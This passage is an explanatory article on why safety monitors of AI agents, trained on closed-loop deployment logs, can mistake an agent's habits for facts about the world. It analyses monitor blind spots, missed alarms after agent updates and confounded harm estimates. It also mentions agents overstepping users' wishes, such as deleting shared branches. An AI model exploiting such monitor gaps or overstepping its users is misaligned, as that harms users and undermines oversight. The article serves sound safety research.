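# Can safety monitors trained on deployment logs be trusted when the logs came from closed-loop operation?

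## What is a harm predictor, and when do its training data come from a closed loop?

A safety monitor is software that checks an AI system while people are using it and raises an alarm or stops an action when it finds signs of danger. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists hardware, input prompts, internal computations and model outputs among the places where developers can attach one. It describes monitoring as one layer of defence among several, since every known safeguard has gaps. Much of the recent work concerns AI agents, which are systems, usually built around a language model, that carry out a task in many steps. An agent runs commands, edits files and calls other programs, and the results affect what it does next.

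A harm predictor is a monitor that estimates the probability of later harm from the current situation, and sometimes also from the agent's proposed action. Developers can train one on a deployment log, the record of situations, actions and outcomes from an AI system in use. But the agent chose its actions in response to what it observed, so the predictor's estimates can reflect the agent's habits rather than facts about the world. Control engineers have studied this problem since the 1970s as closed-loop identification, which means working out how a machine responds to its controls from data recorded while an automatic controller was running it.

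### Three kinds of monitor

A text classifier judges what a piece of text says. Google DeepMind built some to detect requests to its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data. The harmless examples included random user traffic from which Google had removed personal details, and security experts selected and labelled the short attack prompts. Each label depends only on the text. A request for help breaking into a database gets the same label whether or not Gemini answered it and whether or not anyone was harmed. Feedback can affect which texts appear in the traffic, because people reword requests after a refusal, but it doesn't change the correct label of any text. Text classifiers have other weaknesses, and one simple probe trained only on short prompts missed 99% of the attacks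 that Kramár and colleagues placed inside very long ones.

A transcript judge reads the record of a finished session and grades it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one used on sessions with the company's coding agent. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, and a model scored each from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users had approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those where an automatic monitor had made the decisions. The sessions were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so the monitor may not have caused the difference. The judge can read an action's consequences, as far as the transcript records them, so it doesn't have to predict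 them. Identifying the cause of a failure from a finished record is still hard. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) cites accuracies of 53.5% for naming the agent that caused a failure and 14.2% for naming the step.

A harm predictor must estimate harm before the outcome occurs. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) motivates this by noting that an action can look safe at the current step and do irreversible damage only later. Some designs give the agent the forecast as advice it can use to revise its plan, while others use the forecast to limit what the agent may execute.

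*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a monitor on recorded runs of agents. At each step, the monitor takes the task and all actions and observations so far, and estimates the probability that the run will fail within the next H steps, where the operator picks H. The only supervision is the final verdict on each completed run, from which the training procedure derives a target for every earlier step. In one failed run, the monitor raised its first alarm at step 13 and the verdict came at step 20. With a threshold meant to allow false alarms on 10% of successful runs, the monitor caught between 56% and 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. Failing a task is milder than causing harm, but learning to predict either one is the same kind of problem.

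*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor that also takes a candidate action as input. It estimates the probability p that the action would cause specific harms, and compares the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), with the log-odds of harm if the system abstained. If the log-odds for the action are higher by more than a fixed threshold, the system withholds its output. The design is theoretical and has no finished algorithm for preparing the data.

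Feedback threatens harm predictors most because their training label is an event that happened after the agent acted. How often harm follows a given situation in the log depends on both how dangerous the situation was and how the agent usually responded. A forecaster that does not learn from logs avoids this problem, at least in its direct form. *SafePred* (2026), for example, gets its forecasts of consequences from general-purpose language models, and its failures come from their reasoning and the quality of the written safety policy.

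A good score on recorded runs does not establish what a predictor has learned. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the same agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the run and gives each attempt its task's failure rate as a risk score gets 0.900 on AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Within either task it scores 0.500, which is chance. On large benchmarks a predictor of this sort reached 0.945, while monitors that saw the early part of a run scored only 0.50 to 0.55 when the comparison held task and agent fixed. An ordinary accuracy test can miss this confusion between task difficulty and the failure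 of a particular run, and it can also miss errors caused by feedback, which are a separate problem.

Text classifiers and transcript judges have the same problem when their labels depend on later outcomes. If staff mark a command as dangerous because data went missing afterwards, a classifier trained on those marks is in effect a harm predictor. User complaints are an intermediate case, because a user may complain on reading a decision or only after being harmed by it. Complaints of the second kind are missing wherever the agent's caution prevented the harm. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) adapts a monitor to its surroundings using sparse user reports of its mistakes. In simulated deployments the method tolerated wrong labels in 20% of reports, but a test with flipped labels does not reproduce this pattern of missing complaints.

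### Monitors built on production traffic

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes in detail a monitor for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The monitor is a language model that works from written instructions. When the account was published, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before running commands or changing files, and users accepted 93% of these requests. In auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026, the monitor makes these decisions instead. Anthropic tested the monitor on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' real sessions, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic also used the 52 actions to tune the monitor's fast first stage. The complete monitor blocked 0.4% of the ordinary calls and let through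 about nine of the 52 actions (17%).

Those 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or it was flagged only afterwards. The difference matters for learning because a refusal is a judgement made in advance about an action that then has no outcome, while a later flag may partly reflect what the action did.

Anthropic also deliberately limits the monitor's input to the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's own prose, which could lead the monitor to a bad decision, and the results of tool calls, which can carry hostile instructions. This is a sensible defence against manipulation, but the agent read those results and acted on them, so a predictor trained on the same reduced record would lack some of the information that shaped the agent's actions. By August 2026 Anthropic had filled one such gap by also giving the monitor the current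 state of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved work.

OpenAI's counterpart for its coding agent Codex reviews actions that would reach outside a sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent may act freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and received no review. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. To check that the model was not too strict, OpenAI compared its decisions with users' approvals in a sample of internal traffic from March 2026. The company used synthetic cases for dangerous actions because its own traffic contains too few real ones.

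Approval is a poor proxy for safety. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

Some systems log outcomes. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production monitor that records, for every interaction, its decision, the agent's identifier, the rule it evaluated, the version of the safety policy, the delay and the final outcome. The routine metrics leave out raw prompts and responses, which would contain many of the circumstances. The paper also warns that rates of allowing and blocking are not error rates, because calculating an error rate requires cases with independently established correct labels. Other deployments have no outcome labels, and for these *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* fits monitors only to healthy runs. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI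 mentions recording how likely the agent was to have acted differently.

Neither company describes a forecaster fitted to the harms in its production logs. Both describe language models that work from instructions, and both use logs to test and adjust them. Huang and colleagues did fit a forecaster to outcomes, but they used benchmark runs. A harm predictor trained on deployment logs would combine the companies' use of logs with the practice of fitting a forecaster to outcomes, and its training data would have the same gaps as the logs.

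### Open and closed loops

A boiler on a timer runs for the same hours whatever the temperature of the house. Engineers call this open-loop operation because the boiler gets no feedback from the room. A thermostat measures the room's temperature and turns the boiler on when the room gets too cold. The boiler warms the room, and the thermostat turns it off when the reading is high enough. This is closed-loop operation, in which actions depend on earlier observations that earlier actions helped to cause.

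A small linear model makes the difference exact. Leave out delays, and write u for the heating, y for the room temperature, v for everything else that affects the temperature, such as the weather, and r for the part of the heating that comes from the setting on the dial. Then

y = Gu + v

u = r − Fy

where G is the response of the house to heating and F is the strength with which the thermostat reacts to the temperature. Putting the first equation into the second gives

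u = (r − Fv) / (1 + FG)

With a timer, F is zero and the heating equals r, whereas a thermostat has a nonzero F, which makes the heating depend on the weather. Heating and temperature in the thermostat's log are then correlated partly because of the weather, which the log may not record. *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric* (2024) counts this correlation, caused by unmeasurable disturbances, among the central problems of closed-loop identification. It also explains that engineers use closed-loop data because some machines are unstable without their controller, and for others switching it off would be unsafe or too expensive. The same is true of agents, since no company would let one run destructive commands on a timetable to learn what they do.

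The correlation can arise without a closed loop if the controller reacts to the weather, as a boiler with a sensor on the outside wall would. Feedback makes the correlation hard to avoid because the controller responds to the room's temperature, which is affected by every influence on it, recorded or not.

A log comes from a closed loop whenever the agent read the result of one step before choosing the next. This is true of almost all multi-step work by agents. A script that issued the same commands regardless of their results would produce an open-loop log.

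| Control engineering | Heated house | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | House and boiler | Environment: files, servers and people, and how they respond to an action |
| Controller | Thermostat | Policy: the rule, possibly random, by which the agent chooses actions |
| Input | Heating | Action |
| Output | Room temperature | Outcome, including any harm |
| Noise | Weather, open windows | Circumstances that affect the outcome and that the log omits |
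| Reference signal | Setting on the dial | Variation in actions that comes from outside the loop |

"Input" here means what goes into the plant, so it corresponds to the agent's action and not to the user's prompt.

The correspondence is an analogy. Engineers proved most of their theorems for linear systems, in which signals are numbers and doubling the input doubles its effect. An agent's actions are pieces of text and code, and harm often either happens or does not. A theorem about the left-hand column therefore needs a new argument before it can be applied to the right-hand column.

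In the standard theory, the reference signal is independent of the noise. User requests may not be, even though they come from outside the agent and so seem a natural candidate for this signal. Just as householders turn up the thermostat on cold days, a user who knows that a project holds a week of unsaved work may word a request more cautiously, and a user whose files are in disorder may ask for drastic commands when they are riskiest. Sometimes the agent's own earlier steps caused the disorder. A request counts as outside variation only where there is some reason to think it unrelated to the unrecorded circumstances.

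### The running example

Anthropic reports an incident in which a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project. The agent searched the shared server for branches that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The calculations use a simplified case based on this one, with invented numbers.

A coding agent is about to run a destructive command, such as one that discards all uncommitted changes. It can proceed or ask the user to confirm. In 20% of cases the situation is hazardous because somebody needs those changes and they exist nowhere else, perhaps because the agent wrote them an hour before. The other 80% are benign. The agent usually picks up signs of the hazard from the results of earlier commands, and it asks far more often when those signs are present. The log records whether the agent asked and whether harm followed, but not whether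 the case was hazardous.

| | Hazardous case | Benign case |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 20% | 80% |
| Agent asks for confirmation | 90% | 10% |
| Harm if it proceeds | 20% | 1% |
| Harm if it asks | 5% | 1% |

Some harm remains after the agent asks a question because users sometimes confirm actions they should refuse. A fall from 20% to 5% is generous compared with how Anthropic's paid testers performed. How often the agent asks is part of its policy, and a software update could change it overnight. The harm rates are part of the environment dynamics, which are how the world responds to an action regardless of who chose it.

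## Does the monitor predict the world, or the agent's habits?

A harm predictor outputs a probability that can mean any of three things. It may be the chance that this agent will cause harm if it keeps behaving as it does now, the chance that one particular action would cause harm, or the lowest chance of harm that anyone could still achieve from the current situation. An operator can use the last of these to judge whether a safe continuation remains.

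The running example has a different number for each. Suppose for now that the monitor can see whether a case is hazardous. In hazardous cases the agent asks 90% of the time, and the risk is 5% if it asks and 20% if it proceeds. The harm to expect from this agent is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%

If a software update makes the agent ask only half the time, the expected harm becomes 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%.

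| Question, for a hazardous case | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Will this agent, behaving as it does now, cause harm? | 6.5% | 12.5% |
| What would this action do? | 20% if it proceeds, 5% if it asks | 20% if it proceeds, 5% if it asks |
| Does any safe continuation remain? | Yes: asking brings the risk down to 5% | Yes: asking brings the risk down to 5% |

The update changed only the agent's habits, so it changed only the top row. A monitor fitted to the old log still predicts a 6.5% chance of harm in every hazardous case, but the true figure is now 12.5%. If the operator set the alarm at 10%, it never goes off, even though harms among the 2,000 hazardous cases in 10,000 rise from 130 to 250. Refitting the monitor to new logs would correct the prediction, but only after enough of those harms had happened to show up in the data.

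### How the policy gets into the forecast

Write s for the current situation, a for an action, s′ for the situation that follows, and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy chooses a in s. The agent takes exactly one action each time, so the probability of reaching s′ is a sum over the actions it might have taken:

P(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a)

The factor π(a | s) is the policy, and P(s′ | s, a) is the environment dynamics. Anyone with a long enough log can estimate the left-hand side as accurately as they like by counting how often s′ followed s. But different combinations of policy and dynamics can produce the same frequency. An agent that always proceeded, in a world where proceeding did harm 6.5% of the time, would leave the same frequency in the log as the cautious agent in the example.

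If the agent asks in a share q of hazardous cases, expected harm in those cases is 20% − 15% × q, which exceeds the 10% alarm level when q is below two thirds. The monitor can also raise false alarms. If it were fitted to the agent that asks half the time, it would raise an alarm in every hazardous case, even if a new agent asked 99% of the time and expected harm had dropped to about 5%.

The forecast of 6.5% can mislead even if nobody updates the agent. In one out of ten hazardous cases, the agent is about to proceed and the chance of harm is 20%. A monitor whose only input is the situation still gives 6.5%, and the alarm does not sound. These cases account for 31% of the harm. The estimate is correct as a forecast of what this agent does on average, which is useful for deciding whether to keep it in service, but it is wrong as an estimate of what the command would do.

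The log in the example records whether the agent asked, so an analyst who could also see the hazard could recover the 20% and the 5% by splitting the hazardous cases by action. The difficulty so far comes from leaving the action out of the model.

### A monitor fitted to an agent's runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) works out a monitor of this kind in detail. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A human expert first chooses predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the situation. Here the predicates are "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen", and "the agent's time away has reached the limit". The monitor reduces each moment of a run to which predicates are true, so three predicates allow at most eight states. The expert also rules out impossible states and transitions.

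The next step is to record runs of the agent and count its moves between states. These counts produce a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. In the stove example, the agent went from "stove off, in the kitchen" to "stove on" in 31 of 184 recorded moves, so the chain gives that transition a probability of 16.85%. Since the stove does not turn itself on, that probability almost entirely reflects the agent's habit of turning it on.

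Some possible transitions never occur in a small set of runs, and plain counting would give them a probability of zero. Wang and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant α to every count. If the agent left state i a total of nᵢ times, went to state j on nᵢⱼ of them, and could have gone to kᵢ different states, the estimate is

P̂(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + α) / (nᵢ + kᵢα)

with α set to 1. For a state with 30 recorded departures and three possible successors, a transition that never occurred gets a probability of 1/33, or about 3%. That 3% comes from the formula, since the runs contain no example of the transition.

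While the agent is working, the monitor looks up the agent's current state and calculates the probability that a run from there never reaches an unsafe state. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, the monitor intervenes. In one illustration, the agent plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on, the probability of staying safe is 0.86, and θ is 0.9. The monitor then adds a warning to the agent's prompt, naming the rule at risk and the evidence. In the running example, an alarm at 10% harm is equivalent to θ = 0.9. The monitor calculates a probability of 0.935 from the old log and doesn't intervene, although it should, because the updated agent's true probability of staying safe is 0.875.

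#### What the guarantee covers

Wang and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the calculated probability of staying safe is close to the true one. For a chosen error ε and a chosen failure rate δ,

Pr( | P̂(safe) − P(safe) | ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

where the outer probability is over the random sampling of runs. The proof builds on earlier work by Hugo Bazille and colleagues. It first shows that enough visits to a state bring each estimated transition probability close to its true value. It then adds up the chances of failure across all the states, so that the total stays below δ. Finally it uses a number B, the conditioning number of the chain, to limit how far small errors in single transitions can grow into an error about the whole future. The number of visits required rises with the square of B.

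The true probability in this theorem belongs to an unknown Markov chain that the proof describes as "governing the agent's behavior". By the mixture formula, that chain is a product of policy and environment. If an update replaces the agent, the guarantee still holds for the old chain, and for the new one it gives only

| P̂(safe) − P_new(safe) | ≤ ε + | P_old(safe) − P_new(safe) |

More data from the old agent shrinks ε but does not change the last term, which is six percentage points in the running example. The theorem also assumes that the chosen predicates capture everything in the past that matters for the future. Wang and colleagues point out that the theorem does not cover errors from a poor choice of predicates.

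The household agent would need between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. In driving, a car stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time, which raises B to between 10 million and 100 million and makes the full guarantee impractical. A weaker guarantee without smoothing needs 185 to 1,016 runs. The experiments used 30 runs per scenario or task, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is far below the bounds. They present the experiments as a test of whether the monitor is useful with little data.

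#### What the experiments found

The driving tests ran Apollo, an autonomous driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules, in a simulator. The safety rules came from traffic law and often had deadlines, such as moving off within ten seconds of a green light if the way is clear. To handle a deadline, the monitor adds a countdown to the chain and treats running out of time as an unsafe state.

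The monitor gave some warning in all seven scenarios that ended in a violation. With θ at 0.3, it raised no alarms on safe runs, and the average warning came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violation, depending on the scenario. In three of the seven, it was under a second. With θ at 0.5, the false alarm rate was 75%. With θ at 0.7, the longest warning grew to 38.66 seconds, but the extra time is of little use because every safe scenario also set off the alarm.

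One of the driving results shows how an agent's habits affect its estimated risk. In a difficult left turn, the chain gave a slow-moving car a 47.15% chance of collision with no priority vehicle ahead and 56.78% with one. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to Apollo's unsafe yielding. A driver who yielded properly would have a lower risk in the same traffic, so the 56.78% estimate is specific to Apollo at that junction.

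The household tests used an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. The monitor either stopped the agent or warned it and let it revise its plan.

| Response to a predicted violation | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |

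Warnings did much better than stopping at the same threshold. They cut unsafe outcomes by about two thirds and kept 80% of the completed tasks. These are useful results for a monitor fitted to 30 runs, but the monitor was tested on the same GPT-4o-mini agent that produced those runs.

ProbGuard's data came from a closed loop, but ProbGuard did not learn from live use. Wang and colleagues collected all the runs before deployment and did not update the chain afterwards.

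### What "policy-agnostic" can mean

Wang and colleagues call ProbGuard policy-agnostic because it "makes no assumption about how the monitored agent selects actions". This is true of the method, which they applied to both Apollo and a language model using only a sequence of states from each. But the fitted chain depends on the agent, since every row contains that agent's action probabilities. An operator who swaps the agent and keeps the monitor is assuming that the fitted chain is policy-agnostic too, which Wang and colleagues do not claim.

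A fitted chain carries over to a new agent if the two agents take each action equally often in every state. It also carries over where the choice of action makes no difference, as in the benign cases of the running example, where the chance of harm is 1% whether or not the agent asks. If the log records actions, operators can check the first condition by comparing how often each agent takes each action in each state. Comparing overall action rates is not enough, because these could match while the agents differed in the dangerous states.

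Some evidence suggests that different agents do behave alike. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) recorded 357 runs of an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model and fitted a similar Markov chain to 285 of them. Each state in the chain records the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules assign each state one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". On the other 72 runs, the monitor detected 94.7% of violations and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori then ran 19 tasks with a smaller model, Claude Haiku. The chance of moving from "mild" risk to "violated" in one step was 11.6% for Haiku and 11.9% for Sonnet, and they suggest that the task determines the risk more than the model does.

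The task certainly matters, since all 100 runs on research and communication tasks ended in a violation, compared with four of 90 in system administration. An agent told to email a summary of customer records has few options. But the Haiku sample is too small to establish that the rates match, as Dhodapkar and Pishori say. Even if all of its roughly 125 steps had started from "mild", a 95% confidence interval around 11.6% would run from about 7% to 18%. Both models also come from the same company.

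Any agreement between the two would only show that the habits were similar. A run reaches "violated" when the agent does something irreversible over the network after reading sensitive data, so this step is almost entirely the agent's choice. The labels depend mostly on which tool the agent called, and an email with the private details removed counts the same as a leak. Dhodapkar and Pishori also derive from their chain that every agent will commit a violation if it runs unsupervised for long enough. This assumes that the agent always has some chance of taking the violating step. An agent with the same tools and files that never sent sensitive data would have a probability of zero.

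### Adding the action to the monitor's input

The obvious remedy is to give the predictor the proposed action as an input, as in the design by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues. It can then estimate, for example, a 20% risk if the agent proceeds and a 5% risk if it asks. Both estimates remain correct after an update that changes how often the agent asks.

In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) built a failure monitor for robots in this way. One part scores the current camera image for signs of failure. The other uses the image and the robot's proposed movements to predict a compressed representation of the scene after those movements, then scores that prediction for failure. The main measure averages the share of successful runs without a false alarm and a detection score that gives more credit to early alarms. The second part was clearly using the movements, because its score fell from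 0.683 to 0.520 when Liu and colleagues retrained it with the movements blanked out, and to 0.618 when they fed the original version movements from another run of the same task.

To measure what happens when the robot's policy changes, they also trained the monitor on one policy and applied it to another without adjustment. The two policies were OpenVLA, which succeeded on 53.6% of the tasks, and π0, which succeeded on 80.4% of the same tasks.

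| Policy under watch | Monitor trained on the same policy | Monitor trained on the other policy |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.780 | 0.746 |
| OpenVLA | 0.701 | 0.629 |

The monitor got worse in both directions of transfer, by about 4% and 10%. These losses are small given how much the two policies' success rates differ, which is consistent with the idea that a predictor depends less on the agent's habits when it takes the action as an input. The experiment does not establish this, because it did not run the same transfer on a version without the action input. The score also measures the quality and timing of alarms, not the accuracy of the monitor's probabilities, which can be wrong even when it ranks situations well.

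A monitor can be expected to depend somewhat on the original policy, because a run's outcome depends on everything the robot does after the proposed movements. Liu and colleagues label every image from a successful run as zero risk and raise the label steadily to one over a failed run. After a slightly misplaced grip, a clumsy policy fails where a better policy would recover, so the same grip gets different labels under the two policies.

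The same thing happens with any forecast that looks more than one step ahead. Write H(s, a) for the probability of eventual harm after taking action a in situation s. Then

H(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × H(s′), summed over the next situations s′

H(s′) = Σ π(a′ | s′) × H(s′, a′), summed over the next actions a′

where H is 1 for a situation in which the harm has already occurred. The policy has dropped out of the first line and come back in the second. Suppose that the coding agent proposes only to list the uncommitted changes, which harms nothing, and that it will then face the hazardous decision. The chance of harm after the listing is 6.5% with the old policy and 12.5% with the updated one. Adding the action to the input removes the agent's habits from the next step and leaves them in all the later ones.

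*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* tested forecasts of this mixed kind. Given a candidate action, the predictor had to forecast whether a particular step in the recorded run was risky, looking up to six steps ahead in office-style computer tasks. The label for the immediate step concerns the candidate action, while labels for later steps concern actions the recorded agent went on to choose. Safety predictions were substantially worse at longer horizons. Part of that decline may come from having to predict the agent's choices as well as the world's responses, although the experiment does not separate the two.

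The effect of acting on such forecasts varied by agent. In simulated household tasks, blocking actions forecast to turn out badly raised the share of confirmed safe successes from 20% to 33% for an agent based on Gemini 3.7 Flash, but lowered it from 28% to 21% for one based on GLM-5.3-Flash. Each agent's forecasts came from its own underlying model, so these results compare agent-and-forecaster pairs rather than test one fixed monitor on several agents.

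A monitor could avoid depending on the agent's later habits by predicting only one step ahead, but then it warns too late. A car speeding toward a wall may already be unable to stop one second before impact.

### Learning whether recovery is possible

Control engineers have another way to remove the agent's later habits. They replace the average over what the agent usually does with the best action available:

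H*(s′) = the smallest value of H*(s′, a′) over all possible actions a′

The result is the lowest chance of harm that any policy could achieve. Once the coding agent has listed the changes, this minimum is 5%, and the update doesn't change it. Engineers call a function that scores actions this way a safety critic, though it usually measures distance from failure instead of probability.

A critic of this kind protects people only if something carries out the safe continuation, because the agent may be about to make a recoverable situation worse. Designers therefore pair the critic with a fallback policy that takes control when the agent proposes an action from which recovery looks impossible.

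*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents built on language models. It defines the safe set as all situations from which some policy could avoid failure forever. For a car, the distance to failure is the gap to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and for a shopping assistant it is the budget minus the total in the basket. The value of a situation is the smallest distance to failure from then on, if the system does everything it can to keep that distance large. A negative value means failure is unavoidable.

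The guardrail, ReGuard, is a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 language model that reads a text description of the scene and scores each possible action. It learned by trial and error in a simulator. It initially chose 95% of its actions at random, and that share fell gradually to 5%. Its training data therefore included the results of many actions that no sensible driver would take. The labels came from what happened in the simulator.

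In the driving task, the car had to pass two obstacles by steering left, right or straight ahead. ReGuard, driving by itself, reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 39.5% for the best general-purpose language model, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 85.2% for a controller with direct access to the true positions. The shopping task was to get a basket under $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting baskets, the same as GPT-4o, and the small model without the training succeeded with five, though eight baskets are too few to support strong conclusions.

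Pandya and colleagues then used the same guardrail, without retraining, to protect three driving agents of different sizes. It gave the highest rate of safe arrivals for all three. They compared it with a monitor that was modelled on Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, and trained to predict whether the next state would be a crash. That label does not depend on the agent's later behaviour, but the alarm came too late for any steering to prevent the crash, so even with a strong recovery policy the monitor did not substantially improve the rate of safe arrivals.

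Of the actions after which its own fallback would fail, ReGuard recognised only 56% as unsafe. It overestimated its ability to recover from the other 44%. The method has no formal guarantee, and it needs a simulator that gives reliable outcomes, which Pandya and colleagues describe as an open problem for many kinds of agent.

In the paper's last experiment, the language model only gave advice, and a second language model played a human driver. With an ordinary driver, 84.9% of runs succeeded, compared with 53.3% when the driver listened only to urgent-sounding advice. The driver's way of responding is a habit, but for the adviser it is part of the environment dynamics. A safety critic remains reliable when the agent it watches changes, but not when the people around that agent do.

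#### Learning a critic from recorded data

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, show how recorded data can train such a critic even though the recorded agent behaved differently from the best policy. In their notation h(s) measures harm and is positive when a situation is unsafe. The critic Q(s, a) is the worst harm that will occur after action a, if every later action is the best one for safety. It satisfies

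Q(s, a) = max{ h(s), the smallest Q(s′, a′) over all a′ }

where s′ is the situation that follows. Their simplest test problem shows why h alone is not enough. An object moves along a line and must stay within one metre of the centre, and it can brake at no more than one metre per second squared. At 0.9 metres from the centre and moving outwards at 0.9 metres per second, it is still inside the limit. But it needs 0.405 metres to stop, so it will overshoot to about 1.3 metres whatever anyone does. At 0.4 metres per second it would stop at 0.98.

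The training data are past transitions, each consisting of a situation s, the action taken and the next situation s′. For each transition, the algorithm compares the critic's current score with a target made from h(s) and the critic's score at s′. To compute the target, it uses the action proposed by a separate backup policy, trained at the same time to minimise predicted harm, rather than the action the recorded agent took next. Each transition therefore supplies only the world's response to one action. The agent's later habits affect which transitions are stored, but they do not enter the target.

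The critic still has to score the backup policy's actions, and its scores are unreliable for actions that are missing from the data. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the backup policy take control in some training runs. When they replaced those runs with ordinary ones, the share of safe runs in the line problem fell from 100% to an average of 83.87%, and varied widely across three repetitions. In a driving benchmark, it fell to 97.66%. A critic can learn from recorded data about better behaviour than the agent's own, but only if the data include the relevant actions.

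Zhang and colleagues also tested a change of agent. They froze the trained safety filter, which uses the critic to correct unsafe actions, and trained a new task policy with the filter in place. Safety was 99.98% in the line problem and 100% in the driving benchmark, nearly the same as when the policy and filter had learned together. This is the best evidence among these studies that a monitor can keep working with a new agent, although the new agent trained and ran only with the filter. On a simulated humanoid robot walking near protected areas, the filter raised the share of safe runs from 80.37% to 99.95% and kept 97% of the task score.

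FAITH's mathematics assumes that the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and that the recorded situation contains everything relevant. Errors in learning leave the real controller without a guarantee. A simulator can supply all the relevant information, but the coding agent's deployment log omits the hazard that the agent reacted to. Without it, an analyst can no longer recover the 20% and the 5% by sorting the cases by action.

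## How can feedback make a protective action look dangerous?

An analyst who sorts the running example's log by action finds more harm after the agent asked than after it proceeded. Of 10,000 cases, 2,000 are hazardous, and the agent asks in 1,800 of these and in 800 of the benign ones. The harm rates in the example then give these totals:

| | Agent asked | Agent proceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the log | 2,600 | 7,400 |
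| Hazardous cases among them | 1,800 (69%) | 200 (2.7%) |
| Harms | 98 | 112 |
| Recorded harm rate | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| Harm rate if every case got this action | 1.8% | 4.8% |

The last row shows the harm rate if the agent took the same action in all cases, 20% of which are hazardous. If it always asked, the rate would be 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%. If it always proceeded, the rate would be 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1% = 4.8%. Asking is safer, but its harm rate in the log is two and a half times that of proceeding, because the agent asked mostly when it had detected signs of trouble.

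A harm predictor that receives the proposed action but no sign of the hazard will learn a harm rate of 3.8% for questions and 1.5% for destructive commands. With an alarm threshold of 3%, it would flag every question and none of the destructive commands. If the operator used it to choose the action with the lower predicted harm, the agent would always proceed without asking, and harms in 10,000 cases would rise from 210 to 480.

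### Feedback-correlated noise

The hazard affects the outcome but is missing from the data, and it is correlated with the action because the agent reacted to signs of it. Such an unrecorded influence is feedback-correlated noise, which statisticians call a confounder. It can arise whenever the agent read something that the monitor does not receive, such as the tool results that Anthropic withholds from its monitor.

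The error comes from a single term. Write h for whether the case is hazardous, and do(ask) for making the agent ask whatever it has seen. Then

P(harm | ask) = Σ P(h | ask) × P(harm | ask, h)

P(harm | do(ask)) = Σ P(h) × P(harm | ask, h)

where both sums run over hazardous and benign cases. The harm rates on the right are the same in both lines, and only the weights differ. Hazardous cases make up 69% of those in which the agent chose to ask, but 20% of all cases.

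A longer log gives a more precise estimate of how often harm follows asking, but it does not show whether asking raises or lowers the risk of harm. The 95% confidence interval for harm after asking runs from 3.0% to 4.5% with 10,000 cases and from 3.7% to 3.8% with a million.

Testing the monitor on fresh data from the same agent does not help either, because 3.8% is a correct forecast for the cases in which this agent decides to ask. A monitor that used only the action and learned the recorded rates would have an AUROC of 0.61, which is better than chance. A monitor that used the correct rates of 1.8% and 4.8% would rank the two actions in the opposite order and have an AUROC of 0.39, so a developer who chose the monitor with the higher AUROC on the log would pick the wrong one.

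The better the agent is at detecting hazards, the more its log overstates the safety of proceeding. An agent that asked equally often in hazardous and benign cases would record the correct rates. After the software update that makes the agent ask in only half of hazardous cases, the recorded rates are 3.2% after asking and 3.3% after proceeding, so asking seems to make almost no difference. If the agent asked in every hazardous case, the rates would be 3.9% after asking and 1.0% after proceeding.

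### How a heating log can suggest that heating cools the house

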